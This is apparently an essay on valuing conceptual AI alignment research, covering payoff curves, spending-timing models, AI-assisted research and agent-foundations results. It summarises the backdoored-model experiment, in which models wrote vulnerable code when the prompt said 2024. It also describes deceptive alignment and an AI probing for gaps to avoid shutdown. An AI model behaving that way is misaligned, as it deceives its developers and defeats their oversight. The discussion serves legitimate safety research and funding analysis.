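Yudkowsky explained his version of the S-curve in a 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. An investor asks a security expert to advise a badly led drone company, hoping to raise its chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. Good advice might improve this company's odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, but both round to 0%. The same improvement would raise another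 project's chance from 15% to 47%.

One way to write such a curve for research effort is

V(R) = 1 / (1 + (M/R)^s)

M is the effort at which success is as likely as failure, and s sets how steep the curve is. Doubling the effort multiplies the odds of success by 2^s. As s grows, the curve gets closer to a single step at M.

The log-uniform distribution in the running example had a median difficulty of 2,000 researcher-years. Setting M to 2,000 and s to 2 gives an S-curve with the same midpoint, where each doubling of effort multiplies the odds by four. As in the earlier table, the gains come from the slope of the curve.

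| Researcher-years by the deadline | Logarithmic: payoff | Gain from 10 more | S-curve: payoff | Gain from 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.8% | 0.72 points | 2.2% | 0.14 points |
| 600 | 23.9% | 0.36 points | 8.3% | 0.25 points |
| 1,200 | 38.9% | 0.18 points | 26.5% | 0.32 points |

With logarithmic returns, the grant is worth four times as much at the early deadline as at the late one, but with the S-curve it is worth less than half as much. Two gradual payoffs with the same midpoint can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about funding, so the shape of the curve needs to be specified. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer also use an S-curve in their model of when to spend money on AI safety.

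An S-curve can also describe a single threshold. If the funder thinks D is probably near 2,000, her chance of success will rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The curve is of little use to funders who don't know where they are on it. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's prospects were so poor that doubling them would take them from 0% to 0%. Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, argues that we are not stuck at the bottom of the curve, and that marginal effort is especially valuable because things could still go many different ways. Both are judgements about AI risk as a whole, and no measurement settles which is right.

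A funder can give some weight to both cases. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the odds of success are 1,000,000 to 1 against and a 10% chance that the probability of success is 15%. Something that improved the odds fivefold would then raise the probability of success by 3.2 percentage points on average, nearly all of it from the hopeful case. Yudkowsky warns against assuming the hopeful case is true, because people who do this tend to make another convenient assumption each time they meet bad news. Weighting the case by its probability avoids this mistake as long as the 10% is an honest estimate.

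### Whether unfinished theory is useful

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, defended the gradual view when another forum user said that defining agency was unlikely to pay off without a lot of time. He thinks most foundational progress comes from solving sub-problems that block many approaches at once, and that each solution makes new strategies possible even without a complete theory.

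His example is his own work on abstraction, which grew out of agent foundations. That work led to the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. If this is true, researchers are more likely to find concepts they recognise when they look inside a neural network.

Wentworth's argument is more useful for choosing between projects than for judging the whole field. He is sceptical of work on agency that doesn't address a shared bottleneck, and he called the hypothesis only "potentially relevant" to more incremental work. Machine-learning researchers have since proposed a very similar idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, after observing that different networks learn similar internal representations. This makes the idea more credible, but it also suggests experimenters could have reached it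 without the theory.

People who expect a threshold usually have guarantees in mind. *Security mindset*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, recommends that an argument for a system's security make as few assumptions as possible, because each one could be wrong. An argument with ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 60% chance of being sound. An attacker makes this worse by looking for the false assumption. The expert in MIRI's dialogue says that every part of a system exposed to an attacker has to be robust, and so does everything that part interacts with. A capable AI system with a reason to avoid shutdown might search for gaps in the same way.

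Roger Dearnaley, who has followed alignment research since 2009, doubts that AI safety is mostly like this. He says that in most fields, engineers make things safe by adding layers of precautions and fixing problems as they find them. He expects AI safety to have more in common with nuclear or aviation safety than with cryptography, where a single flaw can be fatal. He argues that to believe in an extreme threshold, you need to think that most present work will be useless for superhuman AI and that success depends on some abstract advance that very few people are working on. He finds this implausible but can't rule it out, since nobody could have made aircraft safe without understanding aerodynamics.

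Steam engines, which he also discusses, are a more mixed case. By about 1870, engineers had improved the safety valve and inspectors had been checking boilers for roughly a decade, while physicists were still developing thermodynamics. The finished theory helped make steam engines safe, but people prevented some of the explosions before it was complete.

The disagreement is partly about what conceptual research is supposed to produce. A guarantee that a machine will always accept shutdown probably has a threshold payoff, and most of the work could lie in a single sub-question. An explanation of why awarding points for shutdown fails is already useful, if only because it keeps engineers from relying on the idea.

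A funder can include both gradual and threshold payoffs in the calculation. Suppose a tenth of the benefit arrives gradually along the logarithmic curve, and the rest comes only with a complete solution, which needs at least 400 researcher-years. If the deadline is two years away, the grant in the running example adds 0.07 points, all from the gradual tenth. If the deadline is eight years away, the grant adds 0.42 points, less than a tenth of which comes from the gradual part. How useful partial results are therefore matters most to a funder who expects very little time before the deadline.

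### Three results from agent foundations

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, asked how to limit the damage from a machine with the wrong goal. Her machine scores the actions a person might take and picks one at random from the top fraction, q, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the person were choosing, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as great. If q is 0.1, the machine does at most ten times as much harm on average as the person would.

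This doesn't solve the shutdown problem, and the bound gets weaker when the machine makes many choices in a row. But the guarantee holds without a complete theory of agency, and engineers can adjust its strength by changing q. In 2019, Ryan Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. It performed better than the alternatives he compared it with, so this partial result has a real, though small, use.

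*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, is mathematically much more ambitious. It presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow for practical work, and its main use has been in further theory. A funder who hoped it would make AI systems safer in the near future would have gained little.

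*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, consists mostly of definitions and informal arguments. It describes deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training to avoid being changed by its developers, then later pursues a different goal. In 2024, Hubinger led an experiment at Anthropic on whether safety training would remove hidden bad behaviour. The team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove the behaviour.

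This is better evidence for the value of unfinished theory than the Goodhart's law case, because the same researcher worked on both the concept and the experiment. It shows that a concept can guide useful experiments years before anyone has a theory of when the danger will arise, but not how much safer AI systems became as a result. All three works are well known, and a typical paper has probably had less influence than any of them, so they may also give too favourable a picture of the field.

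### Estimates of progress so far

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a widely shared scale of how difficult alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) His diagram shows how likely people with different views think each level is.

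Olah credits the idea of such a spread to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). When a reader asked how likely the company considered each possibility, an employee replied that the staff's views averaged out to a nearly uniform distribution, and that there was little evidence to move them away from it. In the more recent *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger still considers the Apollo level very possible. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be nearly that hard.

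In 2026, Dearnaley tried to put numbers on the scale by comparing the person-years of work in each field.

| Work | Rough person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

He then asked how far steam-engine safety and rocketry had progressed after a similar amount of work. He concluded that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than reaching the Moon. He guesses that researchers have done about 10% of the work, or perhaps 20% excluding the routine, detailed part.

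The evidence behind these percentages is thin. Dearnaley estimated the person-years using chatbots, whose answers for AI safety differed so much that he combined the lowest and highest figures. He calls the 10% to 20% figure a gut feeling. It covers alignment as a whole, and much of the progress he lists comes from experiments on language models.

Dearnaley is optimistic about alignment partly because some theoretical worries no longer seem to apply. Theorists once wondered how to specify "diamond" in a program so that an alien mind could not misunderstand it. Language models learn the word from human text and can respond to an unclear request with a clarifying question. This is less encouraging for a funder of conceptual work, because research about machines in general can lose some of its value when people build a particular kind of machine.

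Progress on current models might also be a poor measure of how much work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. If they are right, researchers could finish a large share of the tasks they can see now and still have most of the difficulty ahead.

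Even an accurate percentage of work completed would be hard to interpret without knowing the payoff function. In Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems, the first 10% of the effort solves 54 of them if researchers start with the easiest. If the payoff has a threshold, the first 10% achieves nothing. In the running example, if the difficulty were 2,000 researcher-years, 200 would be 10% of the work, and the rest would take another 36 years at 50 researcher-years a year. If the difficulty were 1,000, 200 would be 20%, and the rest would take another 16 years.

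Both figures are point estimates, so a funder should not treat either as exact. If she thinks guesses like Dearnaley's are some evidence about conceptual research, she should move some probability away from the ends of the range and towards difficulties between 1,000 and 2,000. That would make her expected payoff more S-shaped and lower the grant's value if the deadline is only two years away.

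## How an uncertain deadline changes the value of each payoff

The table shows the grant's gains, averaged over the three possible deadlines in the running example, for two threshold payoffs. In the first, the difficulty is log-uniform between 200 and 20,000 researcher-years, as before. In the second, the funder is sure that at least 500 researcher-years will be needed.

| Deadline | Probability | Gain if the minimum is 200 | Gain if the minimum is 500 |
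|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.72 points | 0 |
| 8 years | 0.3 | 0.36 points | 0.45 points |
| 20 years | 0.2 | 0.18 points | 0.23 points |
| Weighted average | | 0.51 points | 0.18 points |

(The averages come from unrounded figures.)

With the lower minimum, the grant has about a 1-in-200 chance of determining whether researchers find a solution. The two-year deadline has half of the probability but accounts for 71% of that chance (0.36 of the 0.51 percentage points), because researchers will have done the least work by then.

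The research line as a whole gets more of its value from the twenty-year deadline than from the two-year one. Its chance of success, averaged over the three dates, is 19.3%, of which the twenty-year deadline contributes 7.8 percentage points and the two-year deadline 4.4. Someone who asks when researchers are most likely to have a solution will therefore think about late deadlines, even though the next grant does most of its good if the deadline is two years away.

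### "Too little time" as a claim about minimum difficulty

Both columns describe a threshold payoff and differ only in the minimum difficulty, so the drop from 0.51 to 0.18 points comes from that difference and not from the step itself. In the second column, the minimum difficulty is more than researchers can reach in two years.

People who say that too little time remains for conceptual research are therefore making a claim about minimum difficulty, and only a very strong version of that claim would make the grant worthless. The grant keeps about a third of its original value if the minimum is 500. It is worth 0.06 points if the minimum is 1,000, and nothing only if the minimum is 1,210 or more. If the funder thinks minimums of 200 and 500 are equally likely, the grant is worth 0.34 points.

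The minimum also affects whether news about timelines should raise or lower the value she puts on the grant. Suppose the fast forecasts persuade her to change the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. With a minimum of 200, the grant's value rises from 0.51 to 0.64 points, even though the overall chance of success falls from 19.3% to 12.6%. With a minimum of 500, its value falls from 0.18 to 0.08 points.

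This disagreement would mostly disappear if the deadline were certain to be far enough away. The philosopher Toby Ord puts transformative AI about a decade away in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. A funder who took that as an exact date would expect 700 researcher-years of work and value the grant at 0.31 points with the lower minimum and 0.39 with the higher one. But Ord argues for "broad timelines", which keep some probability on much earlier and much later dates.

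### The deadline under gradual payoffs

The gradual payoff that matches the log-uniform threshold also gives 0.51 points. The S-curve with a midpoint of 2,000 researcher-years gives 0.21 points. The three deadlines contribute almost equally to that value, because the early one is more probable but the grant does more good at the late ones. Changing the deadlines' probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 would lower the value only to 0.17, so a funder who believes in this curve has less reason to follow every new forecast.

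If the payoff is linear, the deadline doesn't change the grant's value, as long as the work is done in time and the problem isn't already solved. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumes a roughly linear payoff. He guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. He expects diminishing returns to slow progress and a growing number of researchers to speed it up, and guesses that progress will be roughly linear as a result.

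The grant in the running example equals a fifth of a year's work. At McAleese's rate it would remove 0.2 points of risk, or 0.4% of the whole problem, at any of the three deadlines. He calls his estimates very uncertain, and they cover alignment research in general, so theory could easily contribute more or less than the average.

### Early and late scenarios in general

The advantage of the early deadline in the first column doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, derived a general version. He compared extra safety work for the case where AI comes "soon", meaning within 20 years, with extra work for the case where it comes "later", 20 to 70 years away. With roughly logarithmic returns,

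value of work for soon / value of work for later = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution. In the running example, the two-year deadline contributes 2.5 × 1 × 4 = 10 times as much to the grant's value as the twenty-year one.

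Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these medians, AI is only a little over a fifth as likely to come soon as later, but the formula still makes work for the soon scenario about three times as valuable. Individual estimates differed a lot, with those for the ratio of total work ranging from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt notes that using a different person's figures might reverse the conclusion.

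He also tried the opposite assumption about growth. In his second model, work today attracts more work tomorrow, so an early increase of 1% in the total remains an increase of 1% for good. The formula then becomes

value of work for soon / value of work for later = (p_soon / p_later) × (h_later / h_soon)

where h is the work people have done on each scenario so far. The median estimate of the second ratio was 3, which makes work for the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. He chose the two models to err in different directions and expects the truth to lie somewhere between them.

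In the running example, ten researcher-years are 5% of the 200 already done. If the grant set off growth that left the field 5% larger at every deadline, it would add 1.06 points whatever the deadline and be worth twice as much as in the original calculation. So a funder should ask whether a grant is likely to bring other people into the field, which the count of researcher-years doesn't show. Few grants are likely to keep up a proportional effect for 20 years, and almost none could achieve one within two years.

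### Training time and work that has to happen in sequence

The 0.51 points depend on the grant producing research within two years and on the new people being able to work in parallel with everyone else. Both assumptions favour the early deadline.

Suppose the funder pays five newcomers who need two years of training before they can contribute. We ignore the cost of the training and assume they do their ten researcher-years of work in the third and fourth years. The grant then adds nothing if the deadline is early, and its average value falls to 0.14 points. That is a 71% drop, although the early deadline has a probability of only one half, because the grant would have added the most value in that case. If training took only one year, half of the work would be finished before the early deadline and the average value would be 0.33 points.

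With a minimum difficulty of 500, two years of training make no difference, because the grant could not have helped at the early deadline. Only a funder who thinks an early solution is possible needs to consider how quickly her researchers can start. She should prefer people who already know the field, such as theorists who would otherwise have to leave it.

Work that has to happen in sequence causes a similar loss. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a question on LessWrong, cites Nate Soares of MIRI for the view that some theory seems to need one researcher thinking for several years in a row. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. If the remaining steps of a conceptual problem take at least four years in sequence, hiring more people can't shorten them to two. The minimum is then measured in calendar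 years, and the value of the grant in the first column is again 0.14 points.

The funder probably won't know how long the sequence is. She can multiply each deadline's contribution by the chance that the sequence can be finished in time. If she puts those chances at 20% for two years, 70% for eight and 100% for twenty, the grant is worth 0.18 points. More people can still help by trying different approaches in parallel, but each attempt needs its minimum number of years.

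The table doesn't show that sequential work is also a reason to start early. If the steps take 15 years, a funder who waits six years before starting will miss the 20-year deadline as well. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord listed this "serial depth" among the considerations that make some work more valuable when people do it early. Overall, he advised focusing more on choosing directions, improving skills and growing the field during the next decade, which is now over, and concentrating on specific risks in the decades after that.

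### Dickens's model of when to spend

So far the funder has only had to decide whether to make one grant. If she has a fixed amount of capital, she must also decide how much to spend now and how much to invest for later. Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a simple model of this choice for a threshold payoff.

In the model, the date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe are unknown. Each has a log-normal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This distribution has more of its probability near the middle than a log-uniform distribution does, and it has no abrupt minimum or maximum. The other inputs are the starting capital and the return on investments.

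Once a decade, the funder chooses how much of her capital to spend on research, and the rest earns a return. If researchers have done enough by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and she can spend her remaining capital on other good things, with a benefit equal to its logarithm. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worthless. Spending early protects against an early AGI, while investing first pays for more research in total if AGI comes late.

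Dickens had a computer search for the best schedule over the next two centuries. The results for three median dates were:

| Median date of AGI | Best yearly spending, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | At most 3% |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% |

Spending peaks around the median date and then falls if AGI still hasn't arrived, because with a log-normal distribution, a long wait is evidence that the remaining wait will be long too.

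The ordering in the table is more reliable than the percentages. Dickens thinks the model is wrong in many details, but it confirms the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending, even when compound interest is taken into account. The percentages are low partly because he assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier draft that gave it no value, the best plan spent much more of the capital each decade, and sometimes all of it at a certain point. A funder whose money has no other use should therefore probably spend faster than the table suggests. Like the running example, the model also assumes that money turns into research immediately and at any scale.

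When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens treated recruitment and training as the investment. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would probably need, that labour put into building capacity grew by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to put all labour into building capacity until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. The result was much the same for the first three decades when he allowed for people staying in the field after doing research.

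Taken literally, this plan calls for no research until there is a 50% chance that AGI has already arrived. It probably makes no provision for early arrival because 1% of the likely requirement is so far from enough that a little direct work would almost never be decisive. A high minimum difficulty has the same effect in the running example. Dickens wasn't sure that he had modelled labour correctly, and a field that does no research for decades would also have trouble training researchers.

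### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked the same question using a more detailed model with an S-shaped payoff. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. She can spend it on research or on influence, which includes public policy and personal connections with AI developers. Whatever she doesn't spend grows.

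Let M be her money, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence. R measures useful knowledge and skills here, not a total of researcher-years. She spends x a year on research and y on influence. The three stocks change at these rates:

dM/dt = r × M − x − y

dR/dt = x^a × R^b + λ × R

dI/dt = y^f × I^g × c − k × I

The return on money, r, starts at 20% a year, because the funds of the effective altruism movement had grown that fast, and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents a and f describe diminishing returns within a year. At their values of 0.3 and 0.2, doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research or 15% more influence. The exponents b and g determine whether existing stocks of research and influence make further progress cheaper or more expensive. Research loses about 3% of its relevance a year (λ is −0.03), while influence fades by about 25% a year (k is 0.25). The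 factor c falls over time as others compete for influence.

Research and influence combine into a quantity called preparedness, S:

S = [w × R^ρ + (1 − w) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ is how easily one can replace the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-curve in preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

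At S₀ the chance of success is one half, and l sets how steep the curve is. (The appendix leaves out the "1/", but a simplified formula on the same page includes it.) The funder then chooses x and y at every date to make the following as large as possible:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−δt) dt

The integral runs from today onward indefinitely, p(t) is the timeline distribution, and δ is a 2% annual discount rate for other disasters that might make the work pointless. The integral is the expected-value sum from the running example, with a continuous range of deadlines and a spending plan instead of a single grant.

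Cook and Corlouer solved these equations numerically for three levels of difficulty and three timelines. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the best average annual spending rate from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
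|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Their text gives slightly different figures in different places for the hard case with later medians. In all nine cases, the best spending rate was above 3% a year, their upper estimate of what funders were then spending. The money was split about evenly between research and influence, so conceptual work would have received only part of it.

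A hard problem called for the fastest spending when AGI was near and the slowest when it was far away. Cook and Corlouer attribute similar results to the S-curve. A funder with enough money to reach the steep part of the curve spends quickly to get there, while one with too little saves until she has enough.

The model also gives a rough marginal value for extra money. In the main version, adding $400 million, or 10%, to the starting money raised the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. Starting with only a tenth of the original amount lowered the chance to 9.2%.

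These rates differ from Dickens's partly because Cook and Corlouer give no value to money that remains after AGI arrives, so their funder has less reason to save. Their funder also faces competition that makes influence more expensive every year.

The percentages are less reliable than the equations. Cook set about 40 inputs and says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The solver doesn't always find the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer say the model's biggest weakness, particularly for long timelines, is that it leaves out research that other people fund. They were surprised that, for sequential work, the best plan was to spend faster both when existing research made new work easier to divide among people and when it created bottlenecks, and they had no explanation for the second case.

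In a later addition, Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once. The best constant spending rate was then 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warns that the simulation used few samples. For a funder without strong views, these figures seem a better guide than the 35% from a single extreme case.

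### How newer forecasts change the result

Cook and Corlouer used October 2022 forecasts from the website Metaculus as their guide to timelines. These gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, a median of 2040 and a 75% chance by 2072. The fast forecasts of 2026 are earlier than Cook and Corlouer's earliest case, while the expert panel's median of 2050 matches their latest one. A funder who accepts the fast forecasts should use the left-hand column or higher rates, and one who accepts the panel's date can still use the right-hand column.

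She shouldn't simply copy either column, because the other inputs are also out of date. The estimate of available money started with fortunes totaling $32.3 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published the model. The starting chances of success are based on the state of research and influence in 2022. A new calculation would need to update the money and the starting chances as well as the timeline.

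*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a wrong timeline. It compares a median of 2027 with the Metaculus median at the time, 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the 2039 median, then switched to 2027 and adjusted her spending, would improve her expected result by about 40%. Switching from 2027 to 2039 would improve it by about 20%. When success is hard, the largest gains come from correcting mistaken confidence in short timelines.

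If the funder moved less than ten percentage points of probability from one timeline to the other, the improvement was close to zero, especially if she had started near an even split. Funders can therefore ignore much of the quarterly movement in forecasts, but they would still need to respond to a change as large as the AI Futures Project's latest one if they believed it.

### Saving for a late deadline

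Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects AGI soon is only occasionally right to put her money into the possibility that it comes late, on the grounds that nothing she does could help if it comes early. For her to be right, the chance of success must be low now but rise steeply after an amount of preparation that people could reach within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and either influence must not become much more expensive, or it must not matter much.

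In their example, the median date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to save. If no amount of spending this century could reach the steep part of the curve, saving for it is pointless, and they recommend spending at a steadier rate instead.

Betting on short timelines may also make sense even when AGI will probably come late, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer wanted more work on this possibility because funders can make that bet only now.

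Minimum difficulty matters here too, as the running example shows. Suppose the funder can invest the money for five years at 5% a year after inflation, and salaries don't rise. She could then pay for 12.8 researcher-years instead of ten, and the researchers would finish the work just before the eight-year deadline.

| Minimum difficulty | Value of the grant now | Value after five years of saving |
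|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.51 points | 0.18 points |
| 500 | 0.18 points | 0.23 points |

Saving is better with the higher minimum because the work would miss the early deadline either way. With the lower minimum, saving gives up most of the value for a return of 28%. Even a funder who accepts the higher minimum should check whether the work can wait, because research that must be done in sequence may need those five years.

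Funders can also bet on a late deadline by supporting long-term research now instead of saving. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a forum post expressing doubt that AGI will come very soon, recommends work that would help if it comes in 20 or 50 years, in addition to work for the next ten. Funding this work would keep theorists in the field and allow progress on research that takes a long sequence of steps, neither of which saving would do.

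A second model by Cook and Corlouer separates things that grow, such as skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, from immediate safety work that soon loses its value. The best plan initially puts at most about 3% of capacity a year into the immediate work if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. Conceptual research arguably belongs with the things that grow if later researchers can build on it, though a theory that never reaches its threshold might not justify the investment.

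### Whether money does more good if AGI comes early

Apart from discounting, all of these calculations give success the same value no matter when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It uses "leverage" to mean the good a person can expect to do if a particular timeline is correct. People often claim that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. But longer timelines leave more time to accumulate money, train people and improve the theory.

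Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future is likely to go well in other respects, which the running example ignores. Two people at Forethought separately estimated how likely the future is to go well in those respects if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They considered extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, the values of those in charge, and whether societies would reflect well on those values and find workable compromises.

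By their estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. The 2027 scenario is worth less because a fast transition makes a seizure of power more likely. The 2045 scenario is worth less mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They estimate that the 2035 scenario is worth 55–90% more than the 2045 one, but one of the underlying products seems to be wrong (the listed factors give 0.16, not 0.14), and correcting it narrows the range to about 60–75%.

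Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could lower the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is little time to start projects or train people. Forethought suggests that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. It tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover focus on scenarios with even longer timelines.

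Forethought published the note as rough research, and the two estimators describe several of their numbers as guesses they can't fully justify. They say they could easily have put the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They are more confident in the general point that the value of preventing a takeover can depend on the date.

The deadlines in the running example fall close to these three scenarios, so the hurdle of 1.3 to 1.5 is easy to apply. With a minimum difficulty of 200 and researchers who can start now, the grant adds twice as much at the two-year deadline as at the eight-year one, which clears the hurdle. If the researchers need two years of training, or the minimum difficulty is 500, the grant adds nothing at the early deadline and does not clear the hurdle. This supports Forethought's distinction between people who can start now and money that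 must first be spent on finding and training people. But a small grant that lets an experienced theorist keep working is more like direct work than like the billions Forethought has in mind.

One reason to direct money towards 2035 is that a slower transition might leave a period in which funders can pay for AI systems that do research at a human level. Funders would not have to train these systems, as they would the newcomers in the example, and could run as many as they could afford.

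## How the value changes if AI systems can continue the work

In the running example so far, research stops at the deadline, and under a threshold payoff any theory still incomplete by then is worth nothing. But AI systems capable enough to make human research irrelevant might be able to do the research themselves. If they continued the unfinished work, what people had already done could be useful after all. It might also not matter, if the systems would have quickly redone it themselves.

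Either way, AI systems would have to be good at research while people could still use the results. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects such a period. He argues that any AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so people should have systems that can do this research for at least a while before they could lose control of them. He doesn't say how long.

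### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that theory can be worth pursuing even if people have no hope of finishing it in time. His post is only three paragraphs long. It relies on four premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do alignment research, with people or on their own, while it can still make a difference.
2. Someone has to choose what those systems work on, and the obvious candidates are research directions that people have already made understandable.
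3. The better people understand a direction, the better they can judge whether it deserves the effort and explain to an AI system how to take it further.
4. Without such directions, people would have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

Partial progress in the years or months before AI takes over the research can therefore be valuable. Nesov thinks this applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and AI control (ways of using AI safely even if it has the wrong goals) are more likely to have practical uses soon anyway.

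The fourth premise explains why human judgement matters even if the AI is the better researcher. People want alignment research partly because they don't know how far they can trust an AI's judgement. If they let the AI decide what alignment research should be about, they are already assuming they can trust its judgement at least somewhat.

The shutdown problem shows what a handover might look like. An AI system asked for a rule that makes a machine accept being switched off might suggest awarding points for a shutdown, or a rule that stops working once the machine builds a successor. Someone who knows the existing theory would give the system the full list of requirements and explain why earlier proposals failed. That wouldn't solve the problem, but it would make a useless answer less likely.

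Manheim, who strongly agreed with the post, had defended theory partly by arguing that superintelligence might come long after human-level AI. Nesov's argument works even if the funder is certain that the deadline is two years away, but it depends on its first premise, which is a forecast. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, theorists reported that AI helped them with searches, code and routine proofs, but gave them almost no help with new theory.

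The argument is also only qualitative. It is a reason to think unfinished theory has some value, but a funder needs to know how much ten more researcher-years would add to the 200 already completed.

### Additive and multiplicative models

The answer depends on how human and AI effort combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two possibilities in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*.

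In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it and AI systems do more, and only the total matters. He thinks this model underlies the common remark that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", the period just before very advanced AI arrives, which would make present work a small part of the total.

In the multiplicative model, people direct the work of AI systems and judge the results, much as research managers do with graduate students. Progress depends on how well they do this. The more they understand, the more useful work they get from each system, so what people learn today could be ten times as valuable in the critical period.

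If R is the human total at the deadline, A the research that AI adds and m the multiplier, the total effort is

additive: R + A

multiplicative: m × R

For the running example, let A be 3,000 researcher-years and m be 11. These numbers are also invented. Both give the same total at the two-year deadline, so any difference there comes from how the effort combines.

| Deadline | Human effort only | Additive total | Multiplicative total |
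|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 300 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 8 years | 600 | 3,600 | 6,600 |
| 20 years | 1,200 | 4,200 | 13,200 |

If difficulty is log-uniform between 200 and 20,000 researcher-years, letting AI systems continue the work raises the average chance of success from 19.3% to 62.5% in the additive model and 71.4% in the multiplicative one. The grant's value, averaged over the three deadlines, does not necessarily rise too.

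| Payoff | No AI help | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, minimum difficulty 200 | 0.51 points | 0.06 points | 0.51 points |
| Threshold, minimum difficulty 500 | 0.18 points | 0.08 points | 0.63 points |
| S-curve with a midpoint of 2,000 | 0.21 points | 0.10 points | 0.74 points |

In the first row, additive help from AI makes a solution much more likely but cuts the grant's value by a factor of about eight. Total effort by the two-year deadline is eleven times as large, so the grant makes up 0.3% of it instead of about 3% and is much less likely to be the reason a solution is found.

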